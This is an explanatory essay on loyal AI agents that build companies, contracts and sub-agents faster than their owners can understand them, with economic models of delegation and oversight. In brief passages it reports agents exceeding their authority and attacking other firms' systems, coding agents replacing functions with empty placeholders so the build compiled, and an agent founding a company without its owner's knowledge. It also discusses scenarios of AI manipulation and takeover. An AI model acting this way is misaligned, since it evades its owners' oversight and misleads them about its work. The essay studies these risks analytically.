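# When AI agents loyally build holdings that their owners cannot understand

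## What it means to own things a loyal AI agent has built

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as filling in forms, sending messages, running other programs and, where someone has allowed it, spending money. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for, and in whose name the results are held. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same relationship between people and their human agents, such as managers, brokers and trustees, and much of their work concerns agents who serve themselves. A different problem can arise when an agent is loyal. Given an open-ended goal, it may found companies, open accounts, sign contracts and create more agents, all in its principal's interest, until she can no longer follow everything it has built. She still legally owns it all, but people disagree about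 how much she has lost. Some would say that ownership is enough, others that the agent's loyalty is enough, and others that a loyal agent owes her an account of its work that she can test.

In an invented case, an owner gives an agent 2 million dollars and tells it to build something lasting and to keep her in charge. Three years later she owns 60 companies, 400 accounts and 9,000 contracts, an average of about eight new contracts a day. The agent has not stolen or hidden anything. It files every document where she can open it and answers any question she asks. Yet she cannot say what she owns. She could name perhaps a dozen of the companies, and she would be guessing at what most of those do.

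### Title, control and understanding

An owner's holdings are everything the agent has acquired for her or committed her to: accounts, companies, contracts, debts, software, and any other agents it has created to do part of the work. Commitments count as much as assets because a company she has forgotten about can still owe rent.

The agent is loyal in that it tries to do what its principal wants and has no aim of its own that competes with hers. This strong assumption rules out what economists call agency rent, which is what an agent gains above its normal pay because its principal can't fully monitor it. It also separates the question from the incidents of 2026 in which agents exceeded their authority. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026), for example, describes three attacks on other companies' systems by AI agents of Anthropic, the developer of the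 Claude models. Loyalty leaves open whether the agent is corrigible, that is, disposed to keep the principal informed and able to correct or stop it (authors differ on the exact sense). A perfectly loyal agent could conclude that its principal would rather not hear the details.

The owner has nominal ownership of all 60 companies, meaning she holds the legal title, whatever she can do with them in practice. The title gives her the profits and some of the liability. In California, for instance, a person who used an AI system can't defend against a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though other defences remain open, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

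Effective control also requires that the owner can find out what the holdings do, change what they do, and sell or close them without the agent's help. Suppose she decides to sell one of the 60, a company that leases out refrigerated trucks. Her signature transfers the shares, but the buyer wants to know what the company owes. It has guaranteed the debts of two sister companies, and it gets its software from a third under a contract that lapses if the owner changes. The agent knows all this and will tell her. But she might have to sell without its help, because its supplier has gone bankrupt or because she has begun to doubt its judgement and wants to sell for that reason. Her signature would still be valid, but she would have very little idea what she was signing.

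No owner of a large business meets this standard unaided, and the definition doesn't require her to. She may use lawyers, accountants and other software, as long as she doesn't depend on the agent whose work is in question. Control in this sense also comes in degrees. She may control the truck company's bank account, because she can walk into the branch and close it, without controlling the company itself.

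A company that applies for a tax number from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to name a responsible party, someone who controls the entity and manages its funds. Under the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, a person who is entitled to an entity's property but has no authority to direct it, such as a child beneficiary, doesn't qualify. The owner of the 60 companies would easily pass this test because she has full authority over them, even though she lacks the ability to use it.

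Understanding a decision is likewise different from evaluating it. An owner understands a decision when she grasps for herself why the agent made it and what it commits her to. She evaluates it when she reaches a justified verdict on it, which she can do without understanding it, for example by relying on tests or advisers. An accounting firm could review the truck company for its owner and correctly report that the leases are sound business, and she might still have no idea why the agent went into refrigerated trucks. Conversely, a person can know exactly what she has agreed to and be unable to tell whether it was a good bargain. Much of the disagreement over loyal agents is about whether evaluation can substitute for understanding.

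Whether anyone can do either depends partly on how the agent keeps the records. Holdings are legible when an outsider with limited time can use their arrangement and records to find out what exists, who may act and who owes what. Nine thousand contracts in a folder aren't legible, even though they are all available to her.

### What agents can set up today

Small versions of several ingredients of the example already exist, though nearly every report of them starts with the company concerned.

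The best-known case is Manfred, an agent from ClawBank, a firm that sets up companies, bank accounts and digital wallets for AI agents. According to the cryptocurrency outlet Unchained, CoinDesk reported in May 2026 that Manfred had formed a US company, obtained its tax number from the IRS, and held a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told CoinDesk that, as far as the company knew, no AI agent had previously started and completed the process of legally forming its own corporation. The Argentine newspaper La Nación repeats this claim.

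The word "initiated" matters most here, because the owner in the example never asked for 60 companies either. It is also the hardest part to check, because only ClawBank, which built Manfred and sells the service it used, knows what instructions the agent had. Neither Unchained nor La Nación cites a state filing for the company. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, also repeats what ClawBank said, so the three reports amount to one source.

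In June 2026 ClawBank and a second firm, Shodai, announced that two incorporated ClawBank agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract with each other. It was a Ricardian contract, a single agreement meant to work as both legal prose and executable code. According to the companies' account, reported by Unchained, the agents settled scope, price, deadlines and terms of acceptance, signed through an ordinary e-signature service, and linked the signed text to a program on Shodai's system that tracks the obligations. The deal was for a logo, with one milestone. Conder denied that the demonstration followed a script: "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something."

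The deal was tiny, and because ClawBank's agents were on both sides, it is a weak test of what happens when a stranger wants to enforce the terms. The instruction is more interesting than the logo because Conder set only a goal and left the agents to choose the counterparty, what the deal would cover and its terms. The owner in the example did much the same with 2 million dollars.

AI agents can also get loans. Bank of Bots, a US company that sells accounts and credit to AI agents, announced what it calls the world's first loan issued to and managed by one. By the company's account, reported by the payments news site The Paypers, the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key, received the money as USDC (a digital token pegged to the dollar) in a wallet it controls, and will handle repayment itself. The report doesn't give the amount. Bank of Bots underwrote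 the loan based on the agent's past transactions, and also scores agents on their payment history, much as a credit bureau scores people.

The company lends to agents because an agent with a prepaid wallet stops when the wallet is empty, even if profitable work is waiting, and someone has to decide whether to top it up. An empty wallet therefore works as a crude check-in, at which the agent reports to its owner and waits for direction. Credit may well be good business, but it also removes an occasion on which the owner would have had to look at what the agent was doing.

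Services that form companies through a conversation with an AI model are more ordinary and easier to examine, because their providers describe the procedures step by step. doola, a company-formation business, launched one on 30 April 2026 for limited liability companies (LLCs) in Wyoming. Meow, a business-banking service, followed on 28 May with one that covers several types of company in any US state. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, pitches Meow's version to people who want a separate company and bank account for every new product or agent, set up before bed and running by morning. At one company a night, the 60 companies in the example would take two months.

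Crawford (2026), in *Form Your LLC in Claude*, describes one such formation for Meow. Claude asked four questions (type of company, state, name, beneficial owner), then filed the Delaware papers, applied for the tax number, submitted the bank application, issued a card with a monthly cap of $5,000 and sent an invoice. Crawford says that only the identity check needed a person and that everything afterwards ran without further prompts, but also describes giving the agent the customer, amount and description for the invoice. The customer was a friend who had agreed in advance to receive it. The walkthrough is decent evidence that an agent can handle the paperwork this way, but it provides no evidence that the resulting company does anything.

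Other products are for running a business after it is formed. Polsia, whose founder Garfinkle (2026) interviewed, offers an AI "co-founder" that the firm says builds and runs an entire company autonomously. SiliconANGLE reports that customers of Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, can give an agent an investment thesis and let it trade from either a separate portfolio or their main balance.

### The steps that still need a person

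Conder describes Manfred's venture as a "zero-human company", and BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on the blog of a crypto infrastructure vendor, stresses that no human typed the answers into the IRS website. That may be so. Typing the answers and being named in them are separate matters, though, and the IRS requires the responsible party to be a person, with an exception only for government bodies. If Manfred's application followed the rules, it carried somebody's name and taxpayer number. One personal blog, Rentier Digital, states that Conder signed as legal guarantor for the company, which would fit, but nothing official confirms it. (Proposals for AI-run companies in Argentina, where La Nación reports that human shareholders would be optional, and in Delaware, where Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*,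 set out a trial, could change who has to stand behind such a company.)

Identity checks are the most common step that a human has to complete. The operator of the agent that borrowed from Bank of Bots completed one, and Crawford did so by phone, with a driver's licence and a selfie. These checks establish that a real person is behind the account, which is what banks and tax authorities need to know. But the owner could pass a check for each of the 60 companies without learning what any of them does.

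Owners can also keep control over payment. In doola's press release *Start a U.S. Company in Minutes Without Leaving Claude or Replit* (2026), the agent gathers the details and then gives the founder a link to pay. Meow gives the owner more control. Its agents can't move money on their own by default. The owner has to switch on each kind of transfer and sets daily and per-payment limits, and every action is logged. These limits protect her against a sudden loss, but they only cap what leaves the account in the short term, and a contract that requires no payment today can still bind her for ten years.

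An approval step comes closest to providing what the owner in the example is missing. ZenBusiness, another company-formation firm, sells an agent called Velo Prime that proposes its next move and waits for the customer to accept it. Velo Prime can't form companies yet, but ZenBusiness plans to add that. Under30CEO, a site for young entrepreneurs, praises the approval step and warns readers that they can't approve work they don't understand. This is sound advice, but the software does let customers approve work they don't understand. If the owner approves a proposal without understanding or evaluating it, she adds to her legal commitments without learning any more about what she owns.

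### Whether it has already happened

There is no known case of an owner losing track of what a loyal agent had built for her, but this is weak evidence of safety. The doola and Meow services date from April and May 2026, so nobody can have used them for three years. An owner who had lost track might not realise it, and one who did would have little reason to publicise it.

The closest example is Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), though it is close in only one respect. For one week, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. In the market whose results counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to their principals for approval. Anthropic doesn't recommend deploying agents this way. It also ran other markets, two of which gave each participant an even chance of having a weaker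 model as their agent. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, against a median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and the same buyer, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did.

The participants didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each market, 11 of the 28 people who had been represented once by each model preferred the weaker model's results. Some of the 11 may have liked the items better, and the participants were volunteers from a single company. Still, they could easily understand a deal such as a folding bike for $38, but they couldn't tell that the price was poor, even with the results of all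 four markets in front of them.

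## How holdings outgrow their owner's understanding

The owner of the 60 companies has far more to review than the employees in Anthropic's experiment did. If she spends 30 minutes on each of her 9,000 contracts, which is quick for a lease or a loan agreement, she needs 4,500 hours. At ten hours a week, that takes more than eight and a half years.

The 450-week estimate assumes that the agent stops signing while she reads. Over the three years it has signed about 58 contracts a week, which take 29 hours to read. If she had read for ten hours every week from the first day, she would have read about 3,100 contracts, roughly a third of the total, and would be falling further behind every week. She could keep up by making reading most of a full-time job, but that might defeat the purpose of hiring an agent.

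The agent signed so many contracts because each was probably worth having. An agent that can negotiate with almost no effort will take deals too small for a human manager to bother with, and this one had instructions to build. If it signed contracts only as fast as she could read them, it would have to turn away business that is good for her, and a rival whose agent doesn't wait might take it.

### Sixty companies and the links between them

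A careful human lawyer might also have recommended separate companies. If a separate company owns the trucks, a lawsuit over a crash will usually reach only that company's assets. Taxes differ by activity and place, and some licences are open only to local companies. When an agent can set up a new company in an evening, these small advantages are enough to justify one. But each company also has its own bank account, filings and rules about who may sign. If each company files just one tax return and one annual report a year, 60 companies make 120 filings.

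Separate companies then start to depend on each other. A new company has no assets or credit history, so a bank asks an older sister company to guarantee its loan. The guarantee lowers the interest rate, so a loyal agent arranges it, even though it removes some of the protection that came from keeping the companies separate. The companies also share software and warehouses, because paying for the same thing 60 times would be wasteful.

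Sixty companies form 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 ÷ 2), and any pair may be linked by a loan or a guarantee, though most won't be. The truck company had two guarantees and a software contract linking it to three others. If every company had three links, there would be 180 in all, and the owner could read the list in an afternoon. Working out their combined effect would take longer. The truck company is exposed to three companies, each of those to three more, and each of those to another three, so trouble in as many as 39 others could reach it within three steps. Only the first three appear in its own papers. The administrators of Lehman Brothers, the bank that failed in 2008, had to untangle links like these on a far larger scale.

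V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, put numbers on a related problem in 1933, according to Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*. He wanted to know why managers with many subordinates get into trouble. As Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, explains, a manager with two subordinates, Dick and Harry, has more than two relationships to think about. He deals with each man alone and with each in the other's presence, and he has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. That makes six. For n subordinates the total is

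n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

which gives 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 5,210 for ten. The fifth subordinate adds a quarter to the workforce and 127% to the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates, and most probably four.

The formula gives about 35 quintillion relationships for 60 companies, so it can't be applied literally here. Graicunas counted every possible group once for each of its members, so the same three people in a room count three times. His own lower count, without that repetition, is 41 for five subordinates and 1,068 for ten, but it still includes groups that could form and never do. He included groups because people behave differently in them, which isn't true of subsidiaries. The part that mainly applies to the owner's case is the number of links between subordinates, n(n − 1), or two for each pair. That number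 still grows quickly, roughly with the square of n, so going from 30 companies to 60 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 1,770.

Graicunas also wrote that the extra relationships matter much less when subordinates' work barely overlaps. One of his examples was a head office whose subsidiaries are far apart and have little to do with each other. So the agent could have made the 60 companies much easier to follow by keeping them separate, with no shared software and no guarantees. The owner would have paid more for her loans, though, and it isn't clear that she would have preferred this arrangement.

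### Commitments that are costly to leave

A landlord charges less rent on a ten-year lease than on a one-year lease. A lender may offer a better rate if the borrower can't repay early, and a supplier may give a discount to a customer who promises to buy a minimum amount. An agent that expects the business to last will take the better price, and that will usually be the right choice.

In each case the owner also loses a choice that she would have had later. She can refuse a lease if she reads it before the agent signs, but if she reads it two years afterwards, she learns what it would cost to get out. The longer the 5,900 contracts she hasn't reached go unread, the fewer options she has. By the third year, she may have to keep a contract that she would have turned down in the first, because leaving now costs more than staying.

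### Agents that create agents

An agent with 60 companies to run has good reason to create other agents, perhaps one for each company and a few for tax and contracts. The work goes faster, and one agent can check another's work. But the owner still hears mainly from the original agent, which now summarizes the other agents' summaries for her.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, shows how fast a group of agents can work under one engineer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used copies of Claude to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The job took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the busiest times. At its peak the group wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million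 lines, so Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, to read all of it within the 11 days.

He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't neutral about that comparison, but the dates and line counts depend much less on opinion.

Sumner relied mostly on tests that existed before the port, rather than on a full reading of the code. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against the Rust version just as they had against the Zig one. They contain between 1.0 and 1.4 million checks, depending on the operating system, and Sumner reports that the port passed on every system with no test skipped or deleted. Two more copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were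 told to assume that it was wrong. Sumner watched the output, confirmed that the tests were really running, and read a lot of the code with the two versions side by side. When he found a mistake, he tried to correct the instructions that had produced it instead of the individual line.

Some of the mistakes came from agents doing what Sumner had asked. When he told them to get all the parts to compile (turn into a program without errors), they began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, so the parts compiled but those functions did nothing. Sumner caught this and gave the reviewers a stricter rule. An owner who saw only the report "everything compiles" would have had no reason to object.

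Nineteen known errors still got past the tests and the reviewers, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. One came from a temporary number that an agent put in and nobody replaced. It cut the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit.

The tests were so useful for the port because Bun already existed, and its developers had spent years writing down in code how it should behave. The owner of the 60 companies has no earlier set of companies to show how hers ought to work, and a test that each one is solvent and files its taxes on time wouldn't tell her whether she wants to be in the refrigerated truck business. Sumner also kept the new Rust code close to the old Zig code, so that his team and anyone else who understood the old version would understand the new one. To do this, he put off tidying up the code and gave up some quality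 for a while.

### When the owner dies

The owner told her agent to build something lasting, so winding everything up when she dies would be strange. The companies still owe rent and have customers to serve, and closing them all at once would waste much of what she paid for. The agent keeps running them, and her son inherits 60 companies.

He starts out understanding less than she did, because she at least knew what she had asked for. He can read each contract in the files, but he can't find out what she had in mind when she gave her instructions unless somebody wrote it down. The agent has learned over three years what she wanted, and it may loyally keep serving that while he wants something else. If he has a sister and they decide to divide the companies, the guarantees may prevent a clean split.

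*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) presents an extreme case of succession through speculative design, inventing documents from a possible future to find out what could go wrong. Its fictional agents run on blockchains, ledgers that thousands of independent computers maintain together, and nobody can switch the agents off. An agent stops only when its money runs out, and anyone can restart it by sending more. If the owner dies or loses the cryptographic keys, the agent keeps trading and hiring as before. One fictional heir holds a death certificate, a will and a court order but has "no address to serve them to".

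One proposed remedy is a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If no heir comes forward, the community votes to find a new owner. The paper that proposes this standard also describes weaknesses in it. For instance, a thief could forge a death certificate and take over the agents of someone who is still alive.

None of this is evidence that it will happen, though Hu and Fangting do point to a real system, Spore.fun, whose agents have held their own digital wallets since 2024 and create successors that come to behave differently from one another. Two of the questions they leave open also apply to ordinary companies with bank accounts: how much of the first owner's purpose survives several generations of heirs and new AI models, and whether an heir may refuse the inheritance. The son might want to refuse if the companies owe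 more than they are worth, but he can't tell whether they do without working through the contracts his mother never finished reading.

### Why a good agent makes its owner stop looking

An owner may fail to follow her holdings because it would take too long, but she may also sensibly decide not to try. Aghion and Tirole explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate. But if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she does better to approve whatever he proposes, and real authority passes to him.

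They start with several possible projects that all look alike. At least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her and gains B. If only the agent is informed, she approves its choice, which is worth αB to her on average. If neither is informed, nothing happens and she gains nothing. Finding out costs her g(E) in time and effort, so her expected payoff is

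EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that the agent's favourite project is also the owner's. Aghion and Tirole were thinking of human subordinates, who don't always choose what their superiors would want because they care about their own perks and careers. A loyal agent has no such interests, but it can still misjudge what the owner wants, and the formula is the same in both cases.

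She should keep looking until a little more looking costs as much as it gains her, which happens when (1 − eα)B equals g′(E), the cost of a bit more E. Suppose that B is 1 and g(E) is E²/2, so that each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. Her best E is then simply 1 − eα. (Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty is prohibitively expensive, which E²/2 doesn't capture, but the best E in these examples stays well below 1.)

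| Situation | e | α | Her E | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre agent | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Excellent agent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| α falls and she doesn't notice | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| α falls and she adjusts | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The owner informs herself about 70% of the time with the mediocre agent and about 10% with the excellent one. She is right to inform herself less with the excellent agent, because her payoff rises from 0.55 to 0.91 and most of what she could learn would only confirm the agent's choice.

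Then α falls to 0.5, perhaps because she has changed her mind about what she wants or because a new version of the agent reads her instructions differently. She keeps E at 0.10 because that suited the agent she thinks she has. Her payoff drops from 0.91 to 0.52, slightly less than she got from the mediocre agent she was watching. If she had noticed the change and adjusted E, she would have got 0.61. Most of the loss would therefore have happened anyway, but by failing to notice she loses about 15% of what she could still have had.

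Adding companies makes her look even less at each one. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who has several subordinates and whose own costs depend on the total attention she gives them. With the same cost function and 60 companies, the owner has to divide the attention she would have given to one company among all of them. Her chance of being informed about a decision in any one company is then about 1 in 600 under the excellent agent and about 1 in 86 under the mediocre one.

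If α now falls to 0.5 in all 60 companies, her total payoff drops from about 54 to about 29. If she noticed the fall and adjusted her own attention, she would recover a total of 0.09, the same small amount as with one company. With holdings on this scale, noticing that the agent has got worse does her very little good if all she can do is check more of its decisions herself. She would have to correct or replace the agent, and to replace it she would need to be able to run the companies without its help.

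A boss can benefit from supervising human subordinates less closely. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to find good projects, so in Aghion and Tirole's model a busy boss gets more initiative from her staff. They even conclude that the best-run firm always keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because this limits how much they can interfere. An AI agent presumably doesn't lose initiative when its owner reads the contracts, so she gains less by not reading them.

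Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a human employee who works alongside an AI system. The more often the AI finds the answer, the less effort the employee makes, so the employer can be better off with a less reliable AI. In the simplest version of their example, the employee wants exactly what the employer wants and, without the AI, always finds the best project. The employer's payoff is then 1 with no AI, 0.75 with an AI that finds the answer half the time, and 0.91 with one that finds it 90% of the time. The example favors doing without AI because the employee never fails alone, but people do seem to react as the model predicts. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. According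 to the abstract on the Innovation Growth Lab's site, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one.

The owner has more reason to stay alert than recruiters working for a fee, because she loses her own money when she stops paying attention and they don't. But in the first model, even an owner who counts every cost correctly looks at very little if her agent is good.

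### What the model leaves out

Aghion and Tirole's principal knows α, but the owner has to estimate it. She can learn about it only by examining decisions, and a high α gives her less reason to examine them. The model also leaves out that she faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, which partly determines how serious this problem is. Suppose she keeps informing herself about one decision in ten. While α is 0.95, she will find the agent proposing something other than her own favourite about once in every 216 decisions. If α drops to 0.5, this will happen about once in 22, and at eight contracts a day she should notice the change within weeks. If α slips only to 0.90, it will happen about once in 108, a change she could much more easily put down to chance. Light checking therefore protects her fairly well against a sudden change but poorly against a slow one.

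In the model, the owner also knows either everything about a decision or nothing. A real owner will more often know something misleading. For example, she may know that the truck company is profitable but not know about its guarantees.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that the agent's choice is worth something to her on average, so that approving it blindly is never a mistake. In a footnote, they acknowledge that an agent could make very bad decisions, and give this as a reason for the principal to keep the right to overrule it. Suppose, contrary to their assumption, that the excellent agent's choices lose her as much as her best project would have earned, so that α is −1, and that she still looks at only one decision in ten. Her payoff is then about −0.76, compared with 0 if she had done nothing. A loyal agent would never do this on purpose, but it could do it by mistake, for example by guaranteeing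 a large loan because it wrongly believed that she wanted to grow however great the risk.

The basic model also treats the effort of looking at a decision as fixed. A loyal agent can reduce that effort by keeping good records, but the benefit is limited. If the records halve it, an owner with the excellent agent will look at about 20% of its decisions instead of 10%. In the owner's case the effort has been growing, because every new company and guarantee adds to what she has to learn before she can judge the next one. If it has doubled by the time α falls to 0.5, noticing and adjusting would gain her only about 0.03, instead of the 0.09 she would have gained had it stayed the same.

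## The view that legal ownership is enough

On the view that legal ownership is enough, the owner of the 60 companies has no more to complain about than an index fund investor does. Index fund investors have stakes in hundreds of firms, can't name most of them, and don't usually feel that anyone has taken their property away. An owner who looks into one decision in ten still knows far more about her companies than most shareholders know about theirs. The profits belong to her, she can dismiss the agent whenever she likes, and a court will uphold both rights without asking whether she knows what the companies do.

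### Owners who stopped running their companies

In the nineteenth century, a typical business belonged to one person or a small group, who ran it or chose its managers. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932) described how large corporations changed this by putting the property of tens or even hundreds of thousands of people under a single management. An investor gave up so much to the people in control that he might become "merely recipient of the wages of capital". He could still sell his shares, but Dissent's *The Corporation in America* explains that the fear of losing shareholders' confidence restrains managers very imperfectly.

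Berle and Means saw this as a serious problem. A defender of the ownership view can accept their whole description and add that people have kept buying shares for more than 90 years.

Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of this arrangement, known as agency costs, into three parts in a 1976 paper that *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls the classic on the subject: what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring her, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still aren't the best ones for her. She shouldn't try to eliminate these costs entirely because, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, looking into a decision can cost her more than it saves.

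According to Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, company directors may end up in a similar position. He argues that once software does a task better than people, directors could meet their duties by doing little more than checking that it still does, much as accountants aren't expected to verify a calculator's results by hand.

### Hanson's argument for smarter agents

The economist Robin Hanson applied this way of thinking to AI in 2019, in reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems become extremely good at whatever is easy to measure, while people gradually lose their influence over society's direction. For instance, advisers would manipulate investors into believing that their money was making a difference.

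Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, interpreted this concern as a claim that smarter AI agents would collect such large agency rents, and serve people so badly, that people would end up worse off than before. He thought it more plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the size of the activity. Suppose a perfect agent would earn the owner $1 million a year, but her actual agent loses 10% of this, leaving her $900,000. A smarter agent that doubles the scale and still loses 10% leaves her $1.8 million. She would be worse off with the smarter agent only if it lost more than 55%.

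Hanson argued that research on agency offers no reason to expect such a jump. Researchers have found that agents are harder to manage when neither the principal nor other agents can see what they know and do, when results are a noisy guide to effort, when few similar agents could replace one, and when agents can easily coordinate. They haven't found that smarter agents are more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid ones.

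For this to work, the owner doesn't need to understand refrigerated trucks any more than the child needs to understand tax policy. The owner compares what the companies earn with what other agents earn, replaces her agent if it falls behind, and collects the proceeds in the meantime.

An owner can judge an agent by its results without reading any contracts, but this can take a long time if she owns only a few companies. Suppose that a company's yearly return varies by 30 percentage points (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to who runs it, and that a rival agent would earn 10 points more on average. If the owner gave each agent one company, she would need about 72 years of results before she could expect the gap in their average returns to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If she gave each agent 30 companies, she would need less than two and a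 half years.

This calculation assumes that the companies' results are independent of each other, which the guarantees and shared software make less likely. Guarantees also improve results by making loans cheaper, as long as nobody calls on them. An agent that signs many guarantees can therefore look better than a more careful rival for years.

An AI agent may be easier to replace than a human one. A new human manager would need the same 4,500 hours as the owner to read the contracts, while a new AI agent could read them much faster. But Kolt warns that dismissing an AI agent may be costly or impractical when a lot depends on it. He also doubts that the other usual tools will work. Bonuses and fines don't motivate software that has no interest in money, though a loyal agent doesn't need them. His doubts about monitoring are more serious. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out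 that a principal picks an agent for its specialized knowledge and so "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". An AI agent's speed makes checking it even harder.

### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in 2020 by searching the principal-agent literature and questioning economists who work on it. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the opposite case, such as a sophisticated firm taking advantage of a naive worker. So although economists haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, hardly anyone seems to have studied agents who are smarter than their principals.

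Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can change the results, so a finding about one kind of agent may not apply to another. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model without this assumption, in which the principal rewards a result and the agent reaches it in a harmful way that she never thought of. He added that nobody should read the existing research as showing that this can't happen. A loyal agent could harm the owner of the 60 companies in this way, because she never told it to avoid guarantees between her companies, not knowing that companies make them.

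Christiano told them that he wasn't predicting unusually large agency rents. He feared that ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich and influential, and that people might then come into conflict with those systems. This fear doesn't apply to the owner, because a loyal agent earns no rents. But rents are too narrow a measure, since they would still be zero if all 60 companies went bankrupt. The owner has to worry about what Hanson calls agency failure, where the principal gets less of what she wants, whether or not the agent gains by it.

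Hanson replied that critics can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions. Real principals are unaware of many things, he argued, and if models that ignore this explained real agents badly, economists would have had every reason to write better ones. He thought anyone who believes AI is different should build a model that shows it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he says Christiano's answer baffled him because he had thought agency was the whole point. He says any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he didn't see why AI would do so more than others.

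Hanson also said that economists do have models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent, and that these models don't show huge rents. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson offered a literature search and three papers. The reader replied that in all three papers the principal was at least as rational as the agent.

Hanson is right that nobody has shown that losses rise sharply as agents get smarter. But he cited 234,000 papers on principals and agents as the reason not to expect such losses, and very few of those papers seem to cover an owner who cannot understand their own holdings.

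### Children who lost their thrones

Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* compares Hanson's young ruler to real ones. Richard III, the official protector of the twelve-year-old Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists rarely deal with such cases because they study places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. He writes that Hanson's argument is "entirely dependent on the assumption that institutions or rivals will prevent" AI systems from abusing their position. Armstrong argues that nobody can count on institutions or rivals to do this, though he doesn't claim that they would fail.

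One reader objected that a list of deposed child rulers suffers from selection bias. We would need to know whether advisers deposed children more often than they deposed adults to show that a gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser is dangerous. Armstrong didn't have those figures, so his examples show that agents sometimes betray their principals completely, but not that clever agents do it more often.

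A loyal agent won't try to take control from its owner. But she still needs someone to catch its mistakes, and the institutions Armstrong has in mind aren't well placed to do so. A court generally acts only when somebody brings a complaint, and she won't complain about a contract she has never heard of. A rival agent would point out the mistakes to win her business, but only if she let it see the records.

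### When nobody can trace the owner

A court also must know whose property it is protecting. Fagan argues that property rights have always rested on traceability, the ability to link a thing to its owner. Where the link is clear, the doctrine of accession gives new property to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected to, so a calf belongs to the owner of the cow.

In one of Fagan's hypothetical cases, a company called Parent, Inc. tells its software, Orphan AI, to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the software sets up Orphan, Inc., which sells a medical diagnostic program built on inventions the software discovered while working for Parent. Fagan thinks current law would probably forbid a company with no people behind it, so he supposes the law has changed. He would still give Orphan, Inc. to Parent, because its profits depend on something Parent created and Parent would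 invest less in such software if it couldn't keep the results.

This mostly supports the ownership view, since Parent can own the business without understanding medical diagnosis. But Fagan says Parent can take control once it learns what Orphan has produced, "so long as it has access to Orphan's code". Legal title doesn't give Parent that knowledge or access.

Fagan would usually apply a rule of first possession to autonomous software that nobody can trace to its owner and that isn't confined to a private server. The software would belong to whoever captured it first, like a wild animal. He adds that tracing can be difficult but still possible, and that software which takes a long time to recover would probably count as ownerless again.

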